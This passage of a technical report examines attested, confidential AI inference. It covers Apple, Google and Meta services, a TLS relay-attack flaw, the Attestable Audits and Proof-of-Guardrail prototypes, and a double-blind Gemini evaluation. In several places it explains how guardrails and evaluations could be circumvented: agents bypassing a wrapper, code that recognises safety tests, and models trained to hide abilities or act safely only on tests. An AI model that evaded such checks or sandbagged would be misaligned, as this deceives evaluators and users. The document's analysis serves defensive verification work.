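Apple could release server software that copies prompts, but it would have to log the release and later publish the image, leaving permanent evidence. It could certify a rigged server that reports false measurements, but it would have to deceive or recruit people from three teams and get past the outside observer. It could also change the phone's software to skip the check, but researchers reverse-engineer that software, as Dittmar and colleagues did, and a change sent to millions of phones is hard to hide.

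The same obstacles protect Apple from its own staff, since a single dishonest engineer cannot log in to a server or secretly install a different program. This protection is a considerable improvement on a written privacy policy and doesn't depend on Apple's good intentions.

#### The case that Apple remains the root of trust

The opposing argument is that each obstacle depends on something Apple controls. Mortensen, whose company sells a similar service, points to the keys inside the servers. If Apple generated them insecurely or kept copies, the attestations would prove nothing, and users cannot check how Apple made them. Apple's devices also accept only software that Apple has approved, whether it runs on Apple's machines or Google's. The second root of trust on Google Cloud therefore guards against a faulty or dishonest chip vendor but not against Apple.

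The two arguments concern different threats, and both are largely right. The system gives strong protection against an intruder in the data centre or a single insider. It works mainly as a deterrent against Apple as a whole, because a phone cannot detect a bad release, but the log preserves evidence that somebody may later find. An evaluator who had to guard against Apple itself would need more safeguards. Apple could provide many of them without redesigning the service, by having outsiders countersign the log, publishing each software image before phones accept it, and making the builds reproducible.

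### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. MacRumors' *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025) reports that the service first supported features of the Pixel 10 phone, such as an assistant that makes suggestions and an app that summarises recordings. The phone uses remote attestation and an encrypted connection, and the service is designed to keep the data from Google's engineers and administrators. The Gemini models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Like Apple, Google designs the AI chips, operates the servers and makes the phone.

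Google gave outsiders less to check at launch than Apple did. Its technical brief cites an external auditor's finding that the design meets strict privacy and security guidelines, and links to a review by the security company NCC Group. Google left "deeper independent verifiability" on its roadmap. A design review can find mistakes in the plan, but it cannot show users which software a server is running. Apple provides a log, downloadable software images and a research environment, so anyone with a suitable Mac can repeat the inspection after each release.

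## Meta's Private Processing and attested connections

Meta runs a service similar to Apple's, called Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp. It uses AMD and Nvidia chips that any company can buy, so it is closer than Apple's to what an outside evaluator could set up. It also illustrates a problem in many attested systems, where a phone can receive a true attestation of one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another.

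### How Private Processing works

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the devices of the people in a chat can read them. Large models do not fit on a phone, so Private Processing runs them on Meta's servers inside a TEE, which is meant to prevent even Meta from seeing the messages. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised that the AI features using it would be optional and that people could exclude sensitive chats from them. Private Processing now also supports WhatsApp's Incognito Chat with an AI, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

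Meta last updated its design paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), on 20 October 2026. The service runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and Nvidia H100 graphics processors in confidential mode. As in Apple's system, anonymous tokens and an outside company's relay make it hard to steer a chosen person to a chosen server. The attestation builds up in layers:

1. AMD's secure processor takes the launch measurement, which covers a small initial file system.
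2. The initial file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks it.
3. The virtual machine compares the graphics processor's attestation with reference values from Nvidia and shuts down if they differ.
4. An agent in the main file system checks the programs, model weights and prompts that load next. Each needs a signed entry in an outside log, and the agent includes these entries in every attestation.

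The last step covers files that a launch measurement would miss. The phone checks AMD's signature, the firmware version and the log entries. Meta does not list the graphics processor among the phone's checks, so the phone relies on the virtual machine to have checked it.

Cloudflare keeps Meta's log, whereas Apple keeps its own. Meta describes its log as a simple one without a Merkle tree, so outsiders cannot get proof that entries have only been added and have to trust Cloudflare not to alter it. Meta has promised to release the logged programs to eligible researchers, but it keeps the models and system prompts private, so a researcher can tell from the hash that a model has changed but cannot examine the model.

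Some information leaves the TEE by design. When a user's question needs current information, the model can send up to five search queries, each of up to 100 characters, in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass them to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries, and it shows the user each one. Users can switch searching off, but the attestation is valid whether it is on or off.

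### The two outside audits

Two security companies audited the service in 2025. NCC Group (2025) found no way in the source code to use people's data for other purposes. It pointed out that the guarantees depend mainly on AMD's and Nvidia's technologies, which are fairly new and have "imperfect track records". It also said that full verifiability would require every file to be open source and covered by attestation.

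Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully resolved 16 before launch and partly resolved four, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The remaining eight issues were minor, and Meta explained why it left them unresolved.

One high-severity issue was that the attestation contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into a server once could have copied its attestation and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. Each attestation now includes a random number from the phone, so an old one no longer works, but a new one can still be used on the wrong connection.

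### A true attestation on the wrong connection

Phones connect to the service with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Each connection starts with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on a shared secret and derive from it the keys that encrypt everything they send afterwards. For each connection, Meta's virtual machine creates a new key pair and puts the hash of the public key in the attestation. The evaluator in the opening example relied on a similar attestation, whose 64 free bytes held the hash of the machine's network key.

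This link holds only while the private key stays inside the attested machine. An attacker who obtains that key can present the genuine server's attestation while holding the connection on a different machine. The phone's checks all pass, because the chip is genuine, the software is approved, the random number is new and the key matches, but the phone is sending its messages to the attacker. Researchers call this a relay attack. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which introduced the protocol that Meta uses, warned of such attacks and put the public key in the attestation to prevent them.

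In a diversion attack, the client's connection ends at an attested machine, but not the intended one. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces this to protocols that send attestation evidence in place of the certificate that normally names the server. The client can check what software the machine runs but not whose machine it is. Meta now logs the identities of its authorised processors, which should help phones reject machines whose processors are not on the list. The list does not help against relaying, because the attestation then comes from one of Meta's own processors.

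#### Seven bindings, none of them secure

In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (2026), Muhammad Usama Sardar (TU Dresden), Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet distinguish attestation before, during and after the handshake. Meta uses attestation during the handshake, and an official of the Internet Engineering Task Force had asked for an exhaustive study of that approach.

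They used ProVerif, a program for analysing security protocols. Researchers describe the protocol in formal rules, specify what an attacker can do and state a property that should always hold. ProVerif then searches for a sequence of messages that violates the property. It treats the encryption as unbreakable, so a violation points to a mistake in the protocol's logic. In this analysis, the attacker could also learn the private key that the attestation certifies. The property they tested was that the attestation and the connection's secret keys belong to the same two endpoints.

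Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues tested seven ways of binding an attestation to a connection, and none prevented relaying. Their 2026 paper, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, summarises the results, which the ESORICS security conference accepted after peer review.

| What the attestation includes | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| The client's random number from the TLS handshake | No product listed |
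| A separate random number for the attestation | No product listed |
| An "early exporter", a value TLS derives at the start of the handshake | No product listed |
| The server's public key | No product listed |
| The attestation number and the early exporter | No product listed |
| The attestation number and the public key | Meta's Private Processing, Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium |
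| The attestation number, the early exporter and the public key | An early draft of an internet standard |

Trail of Bits describes Meta's random number as the one from the TLS handshake, which would make Meta's binding slightly different. This hardly matters, because neither number is secret, and Sardar and colleagues argue that the attestation must include something derived from a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. The keys that encrypt the actual messages do not exist until the handshake is nearly over, so an attestation sent earlier cannot include them.

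#### How serious the flaw is

The attacker needs the private key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* says getting it takes physical access or an advanced attack that infers secrets from the processor's behaviour. If Meta's servers work as its paper describes, the attacker would also have to obtain a new key for every connection while the phone waited. Sardar and colleagues reply that keys can leak in other ways, such as when faulty software or hardware generates predictable ones. They cite a flaw that could make some AMD processors return insufficiently random numbers, but say that this does not prove any particular product was compromised.

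The flaw is publicly recorded as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to VulDB's *CVE-2026-33697 in cocos*, the record covers only versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a platform for computing on confidential data, on both AMD and Intel hardware. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) recorded no known exploitation in late March. The researchers also apply the finding to the other products.

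| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published a security advisory on 23 March 2026 |
| Confidential Computing Consortium project | The vulnerable code went into an archive on 22 July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory on 29 July; the researchers still considered it vulnerable in September |
| Privasys | Published advisories on 3 September and moved to attestation after the handshake the next day |
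| Meta's Private Processing | The October 2026 design keeps the same binding |

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepts the finding and names Meta's service among the affected systems. Meta's design paper does not discuss relaying. To protect against a stolen connection key, Meta relies on the phone's random number, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old attestation but not from relaying a new one. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw lies in one way of binding attestation to a connection, not in the hardware. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the formal analysis supports this argument.

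#### Possible repairs

Attestation after the handshake can include a value derived from the connection's shared keys. A relaying attacker has one connection to the phone and another to the genuine server, each with different keys, so an attestation made for one does not match the other. Sardar's talk, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, presents one such proposal, which was still undergoing formal analysis. The talk also notes that Trail of Bits' review of Meta's service missed the relay attack. Trail of Bits nevertheless recommends the same type of fix. Another design, TLSLatch, ties attestation to the current connection without changes to existing applications or their TLS software, according to *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026).

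The Internet Engineering Task Force's SEAT working group is trying to agree on a standard. In November 2025, the official responsible for the group said that nothing was excluded yet, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*. In March 2026, Yaron Sheffer asked the group to adopt a revised proposal for attestation during the handshake, and Sardar objected that it was still outside the group's charter, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*.

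An older proposal was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July. That month the group published a first version of its requirements, Mihalcea's *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (2026), and the chairs intend to judge the proposals against it. The revised proposal that Sheffer supports adds a second attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues accept that this may prevent relaying but see no reason to keep the first attestation.

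### Inputs outside the measurement

An attestation on the right connection still covers only what was measured. Trail of Bits found that Meta's virtual machine loaded some settings after the measurement. A malicious insider could have used those settings to run extra code without invalidating the attestation. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain. Drinor found a similar problem in Apple's service.

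The auditors also found that Meta's boot measurement did not cover the ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. In a confidential virtual machine, these tables come from the hypervisor, which the TEE is supposed to guard against. Doctored tables could have exposed the protected memory. Meta wrote a new bootloader that verifies the tables, so tampering now changes the measurement. GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Contrast.

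The phone's check of the firmware version had a related fault. It accepted the version stated in the attestation, but old, compromised firmware could have reported a false version. The phone now takes the version from a certificate signed by AMD. Trail of Bits advises developers to treat all unmeasured data as hostile and to test with malicious inputs.

### Questions an auditor should ask

AMD's signature shows that the chip is genuine, but the chip could be in an attacker's building. An auditor therefore needs a trustworthy list of the operator's processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way to prove which organisation a machine belongs to, and argues that this also counters relaying if physical attacks on that organisation's machines are infeasible. This defence would not cover keys that leak through faulty software. The auditor should also check which machine a GPU attestation comes from,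 because researchers have passed off one machine's GPU attestation as another's.

To show which connection it belongs to, the attestation should include a value derived from that connection's shared keys. If the evaluator only needs a score, it is simpler for the measured test program to hash the score with the evaluator's random number and put the result in the attestation's 64 free bytes. The chip's signature then covers the score, whichever connection carries it. This does not protect secret test prompts, which the evaluator still has to send to the machine.

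The operator should list everything that enters the machine after launch and explain how the software checks it. For an AI test, the list should include the model weights, the system prompt and the settings that control how the model generates answers, since each can change the score.

A random number in the attestation shows that the signature is new, but the launch measurement dates from when the virtual machine started. The auditor also needs to know how quickly the operator can withdraw a faulty version. Meta publishes a new list of withdrawn software every three hours, but each list remains valid for 24 hours, so a server could present an old list and keep running a withdrawn version for most of a day.

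## Two prototypes of attested AI safety checks

Apple and Meta use attestation to protect what users write, but their attestations don't cover the model's safety. Two research prototypes use similar hardware to attest a safety check. Attestable Audits runs a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, inside a TEE and publishes a signed score. Proof-of-Guardrail produces signed evidence that an AI agent's answer passed through a particular safety filter.

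### Attestable Audits

In the opening example, the evaluator published its test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) assumes that both sides have secrets. The model provider won't share its weights, and the auditor shows its test only to a regulator, because a provider that knew the questions could prepare the model for them. The computer belongs to a third party.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the test questions.
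2. A TEE starts from a public system image, creates a key pair and publishes an attestation containing the image's measurement and the public key.
3. The model provider checks this attestation, encrypts the model for that key and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test. Only the TEE can decrypt them.
4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, because either the model or the test could contain malicious code, and produces a single overall score.
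5. The TEE publishes the score in a transparency log, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test.
6. When the provider later offers the model to the public, it loads the model into another TEE. This TEE fetches the audit's attestation from the log, hashes the model and shuts down if the hashes differ.
7. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a new attestation, which covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. If the answer is dangerous, the user can show this attestation to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

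In the earlier cases, outsiders had only the company's word that customers got the tested model. Steps 6 and 7 let each user check.

If the model is too big for the TEE, another TEE can quantise it before the audit, storing each weight with fewer bits, and sign the hashes of both versions. The published protocol leaves out the replacement of old keys and protection against replayed messages, both of which a real system would need.

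#### Checking one score

This example replaces the real hash with the toy hash from the earlier examples, the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the full model consists of the numbers 70 and 19 and has the hash 35. The quantised version consists of 31 and 62 and has the hash 58. The test consists of 22 and 45 and has the hash 14. The system image has the measurement 28. The provider advertises that its model gave 12 toxic answers to 500 prompts.

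A reader first checks that the hardware vendor's signatures are valid, then compares four values.

| Value from the audit | What the reader compares it with | What a match shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| System image: 28 | The measurement of an image built from the published source | The published audit program ran | Whether that program has flaws |
| Tested model: 58 | The pair 35 and 58 in the attestation from the quantising step | The tested model came from the full model | Whether the full model would get the same score |
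| Test: 14 | The hash of the test that the regulator approved | The approved test ran | Whether the secret questions are any good |
| Score: 12 | The score that the provider advertises | Nobody changed the score after the run | Whether an earlier run gave a worse score |

If the provider later tried to serve a model with one weight changed, for example with weights of 31 and 63, the hash would be 59 and the TEE would shut down.

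The comparison in the last row works only if the hardware signs the score. Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation binds the score to the model and the test. But in the pseudocode in their paper, the hardware signs only the two hashes, 58 and 14, and the TEE publishes the score separately. If a system were built that way, somebody could change the 12 to a 2 and every signature would still be valid. Adding the score to the signed data would fix this.

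A provider might want to repeat an audit until it gets a good score. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can score differently on the same test. The prototype's quantised model answered between 48.6% and 52.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, the general knowledge test, in three set-ups, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the spread to this randomness. The provider can't repeat an audit alone, because the auditor has to send the test to each new TEE, but the reader still has to rely on the auditor to report every run.

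#### Speed and cost

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, quantised to 4 bits per weight. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a summarising test called XSum, and ToxicChat, which checks whether a model produces toxic text. They repeated the tests without a TEE on ordinary processors, and with the unquantised model on an Nvidia L40S graphics processor.

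| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the TEE and about 8 minutes on the graphics processor. Most of the gap comes from running the language model without a graphics processor, because Nitro Enclaves did not support one. The TEE itself adds little delay, since running on the same number of cores without it was only about 10% faster. The price roughly doubled because the TEE needed a larger machine.

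Schnabl and colleagues say the TEE costs 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor. But that figure matches the four-core run without a TEE, and the prices in the table put the run with a TEE at about 48 times. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on graphics processors with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

The scores also show why the quantising step needs care. On ToxicChat the quantised model gave 12 toxic answers and the full model 13, a difference too small to mean anything. On MMLU the quantised model did 7.5 percentage points worse, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. Schnabl and colleagues regard an audit of the quantised model as a valid approximation of an audit of the full one. The attestation proves only that the quantised model was made from the full one, so a regulator would want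 evidence that the two behave alike on the test in question.

#### Who must be trusted

The provider and the auditor don't have to trust each other, but both have to trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype is Amazon. As with attested builds, they can repeat the work on several vendors' hardware, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. But repeating an audit this way increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose both the weights and the test.

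Schnabl and colleagues also rely on memory encryption to protect against people with physical access to the machine, but attacks such as TEE.fail have since undermined that assumption for some processors. They acknowledge that a TEE doesn't stop users from extracting parts of a model through their prompts.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

An audit describes a model before people use it. Many developers also rely on a guardrail, a program that checks a running AI system's inputs, actions or answers and blocks those that break its rules. A user talking to somebody else's AI agent on a messaging service can't tell whether the guardrail is on, and the developer may not want to reveal how the agent works.

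Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, put the guardrail inside an open-source wrapper program. The TEE measures the wrapper at the start, and the wrapper then loads the developer's private agent. Everything the agent receives, does or writes has to pass through the wrapper. For each answer, the wrapper asks the hardware to sign the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the conversation:

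`signed hash = H(input, answer)`

The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public source code, then hashes the input and the answer and checks the result against the attestation. The attestation doesn't record the guardrail's verdict, so the user infers that the guardrail ran from the fact that the measured program never releases an answer without running it. This inference depends on someone having read the program carefully.

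#### Tests and overhead

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and send messages for its owner. It ran on Nitro Enclaves and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. They tested two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which searches the web to check factual claims.

To simulate tampering, they changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times and the answer 100 times. Verification failed every time. This confirms that they had connected the parts correctly, but hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes. None of the tests checked whether a harmful answer could get past a guardrail that was running normally.

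The TEE made generating answers and running the guardrails 25% to 38% slower. Jin and colleagues report an average of 34%, which matches the two measurements with Llama Guard 3, but all four measurements average 30%. An attestation took about 100 milliseconds to produce and 5 milliseconds to check, so a person chatting with the agent would hardly notice the delay. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small machine that can run OpenClaw without a TEE, because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory. For an agent that is always on, the difference is about $130 a month.

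#### Proof of a filter and proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety, because the guardrail can be wrong. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe examples, which would have got through with valid proof that the guardrail had run. Of the examples it flagged as unsafe, 41% were safe.

Users can verify the guardrail only because its code is public, but this also lets a dishonest developer study it and practise until harmful answers get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers while presenting a genuine proof with each answer.

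The private agent may also be able to bypass the guardrail by avoiding the wrapper's checks, if it can run commands inside the TEE. The hardware doesn't measure this agent. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text instructions from the developer, with no executable code. They also advise users to insist on guardrails that the research community considers good, since few users can judge a guardrail from its source code.

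Another gap in the experiment was that all the models ran on outside services. Llama Guard 3, for example, ran through OpenRouter. The attestation could therefore show that the wrapper was programmed to request a verdict from OpenRouter, but not that OpenRouter had run the real Llama Guard 3. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

In the version for Telegram, the signature covers the agent's answer but not the user's question. In the sample conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency, and the agent advises against it. The signature would be just as valid if that answer appeared under a different question. The signed text in the sample also begins with slightly different words from the answer on the screen, although the agent says the two are identical. This may be an editing mistake in the paper, but it is a good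 reason to check the signed text rather than rely on the agent's assurance.

### What each prototype ties together

The table below follows the two papers' descriptions, which in the case of the audit score means the text and not the pseudocode.

| | Attestable Audits, the audit | Attestable Audits, each answer | Proof-of-Guardrail, each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the tested model | Hash of the model that answered | Not covered |
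| Test or filter | Hash of the test code and questions | The earlier audit, through its log entry | Part of the measured program, but not the outside model it calls |
| Input | The test questions, within the hash of the test | The user's prompt | The user's prompt, except on Telegram |
| Output | The overall score | The answer and the audit score | The answer |

Attestable Audits gives a user evidence about how the model behaved on a set of questions. A new version of the model has a new hash, so it needs a new audit. Jin and colleagues present their method as more flexible, because a developer can change the agent without repeating an audit. This also means that a valid proof is compatible with any agent, including one built to deceive.

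A provider could combine the two by putting the guardrail in the measured image and auditing the model together with it. The score would then apply to the system that people use. Neither group of researchers tested this.

### Whether such checks are available

Such a check on a leading commercial model requires the company that owns the model to run it inside a TEE. Ansari looked for this option in the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood on 22 May 2026. Google and Amazon rented out TEEs, but neither let customers of its main AI service (Vertex AI and Bedrock, respectively) run a model in one and check the attestation. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such option.

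Ansari expected this to be possible within two or three years and blamed the delay on the companies' product decisions, not missing technology. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) is less optimistic, arguing that attested inference on a commercial scale would take considerable engineering and a key-management system that does not yet exist for AI.

Signed safety scores were further off. Amazon, OpenAI and Google all had tools for evaluating models, but none signed the results, so readers had to trust whoever reported the score. Ansari classed cryptographically attested results as needing roughly five to ten years of research. A companion survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), also calls for more research before regulators can rely on AI chips to attest that a safety evaluation ran and gave a particular result. The Cambridge prototype had already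 done this for a small model, so Ansari's estimate is best read as applying to large models and determined adversaries.

#### The design from Anthropic and Irregular

In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, published a white paper on the design of "confidential inference" systems. The paper considers three parties: the owner of the model, the user with private data, and the cloud company that hosts both. The model runs inside a TEE, and attestation lets the parties confirm that the software there will not copy the weights or the data elsewhere.

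The main aims are to prevent theft of the weights and to protect users' privacy. Irregular links the design to a report from the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models that need protection from the most capable attackers, including states. A company that built such a system for its own security would have much of what an attested audit needs, but it would still have to run an outsider's test in the TEE and sign the score.

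#### Developments since the survey

Several companies have acted since May. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September. It also plans to open the source code of the software that runs the models so that independent auditors can check that the software doesn't log or leak data, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see enterprise customers' data* (Kerner, 2026).

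OpenAI began testing its version, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers on 25 November. Prompts and answers stay inside "attested confidential environments", according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the product is still an alpha version without a published price. A related feature runs automated safety reviews without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. This resembles an attested guardrail, and *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, argues that attestation can support safety checks as well as privacy. To verify the check as they can in the prototype, customers would still need a signed record of which check ran.

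Smaller companies already sell attested inference for open-weight models. Phala, for example, offers the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on its *Private Inference* page. Two such services had security incidents in November 2026. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that a breached server at Phala had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. At a competitor, NEAR AI, the TEE worked as intended, but an attacker exploited software flaws to run malicious code. Volunteer reviewers had pointed out part of the weakness in August but missed the steps the attacker used.

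Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, which the company zkSecurity carried out in 2025 on a component that both Phala and NEAR AI use. An evaluator who relied on such a service for a safety score would therefore have to pay for a proper review of the code first. The evaluator could instead rent a confidential machine and build the test system from scratch. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but the owner of a proprietary model has to agree to load the weights, as Google did for the double-blind pilot with Gemini.

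## The double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model

On 27 August 2026, Isaac and colleagues at Google announced that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini model inside a TEE. The set-up was meant to keep the model's weights from the evaluators and the evaluators' questions from Google. The evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, provided the questions for AVERI's test. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, provided the program that coordinated both tests.

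### Why both sides have secrets

A model that has already seen the test questions can get a good score without being safe or capable. This can happen by accident, because an evaluator who uses a company's ordinary interface sends the company every question in readable form, and the questions may end up in a later model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of 31 models. Schaeffer and others found in 2026 that leaked questions raise scores, and raise them more in larger models.

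*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the questions could also deliberately train a model to hide its abilities on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. Developers often promise not to record an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator has no way to check.

The evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but the developer would then have to share the weights. The weights of a leading commercial model are expensive to produce, and a thief could misuse them. Some evaluators get direct access for work that requires it, such as studying a model's internal activity, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

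### The 2024 rehearsal

Since 2017, OpenMined has worked on PySyft, a program that lets one organisation run code on another's data or model without receiving a copy. Each side provides a mock, an invented substitute in the same format as the original, so that the other side can write and debug its code.

In 2024, OpenMined tried this with staff of the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used no secret material. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old public model, instead of its own models, and the institute provided five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. The TEE ran on Microsoft's cloud, on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that verified the attestations.

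A researcher wrote the test using the mocks and submitted it with rules on what it could read, what it could output and when it could run. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The TEE then received the model and the questions over encrypted connections, ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. A real evaluation would probably take longer, because neither organisation had anything to lose in this trial if the protection failed.

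Participants also complained that the system showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something closer to the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is encrypted without making people read the certificates. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture. This didn't matter for GPT-2, but a company would want to hide the architecture of its own models.

### Approving code that the other side cannot fully read

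Trask and colleagues explain the basic idea with an example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on an open-source program that compares two numbers, start it in a TEE and check the attestation. Each then enters a balance, and the program outputs who has more and deletes everything.

The two sides of an AI evaluation often can't both read the whole program, as the millionaires can. The company's inference code, which uses the weights to turn a prompt into an answer, may contain trade secrets, and the evaluator may want to hide its scoring method.

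PySyft's developers therefore let each side hide parts of its code, but they limit what those parts can do. Even a secret model consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, most of which are in public libraries like PyTorch. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code uses only operations from an approved list. None of the approved operations can open a network connection, so the company's hidden code cannot send the questions out of the TEE.

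The evaluator's hidden code needs a stricter list because it helps produce the result. If the code could copy the weights into the result, it would leak them without using a network.

An approved list controls where data can go, but it does not prevent someone from rigging the calculation. Additions and multiplications are enough to build a filter that recognises safety tests and makes the model refuse more often. The evaluator could therefore be confident that its questions stayed secret and still get answers from a model that behaves differently for customers.

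### The seven steps

The procedure that Trask and colleagues set out for a double-blind evaluation is as follows:

1. The company prepares its weights and inference code, the evaluator prepares its questions and evaluation code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts the TEE. This gives it the power to switch the TEE off, but no other advantage over the other side.
3. Each side uses PySyft to request an attestation of the software in the TEE.
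4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock for the other to practise on. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, with any secret parts blacked out.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code, checks syft-restrict's confirmation about the rest, and approves the code or refuses.
7. Once both have approved, the TEE runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

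The weights and the questions are already in the TEE when the two sides give their approval. Both sides therefore depend on PySyft not to run anything until it has both approvals, which makes PySyft part of the trusted computing base.

### The tests of Gemini

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI and then Singapore's institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model that was about a year old. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* dates from July 2025, and Google had since released two successors. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* describes the later one.

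AVERI's test ran on a machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor using TDX and one Nvidia H100. Google loaded the weights uncompressed, so there was no need to check whether a compressed version behaved like the original, as there would be with the quantised model in Attestable Audits.

The questions came from the reserve of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's institute used its own private questions, designed to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

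| Material | Could Google see it? | Could the evaluator see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Google's inference code | Yes | Not all of it |
| Questions | No | Yes |
| Model's answers | No | Yes |

The table shows what the design allowed, assuming that the TEE and its software worked properly.

#### The code that AVERI could not check

The approval in step 6 did not go entirely as planned, because Gemini's inference code uses some of Google's own operations, which are not in any public library. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check all of it against an approved list. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.

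Trask and colleagues do not say how much code went unchecked or whether Singapore's institute agreed to the same exception. They also do not describe the evaluators' own code or say whether any of it was hidden from Google.

The exception matters because the inference code runs inside the TEE and has to read the questions. If unchecked code could reach the network, it could send the questions to Google. The program that ran Gemini exchanged data with the other software through a channel inside the machine, but Trask and colleagues don't report what would have stopped it from also opening a network connection.

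#### Missing results

Trask and colleagues do not publish the number of questions or the scores for either evaluator. Their paper is therefore evidence that such a test is possible, but it doesn't tell readers how safe Gemini is.

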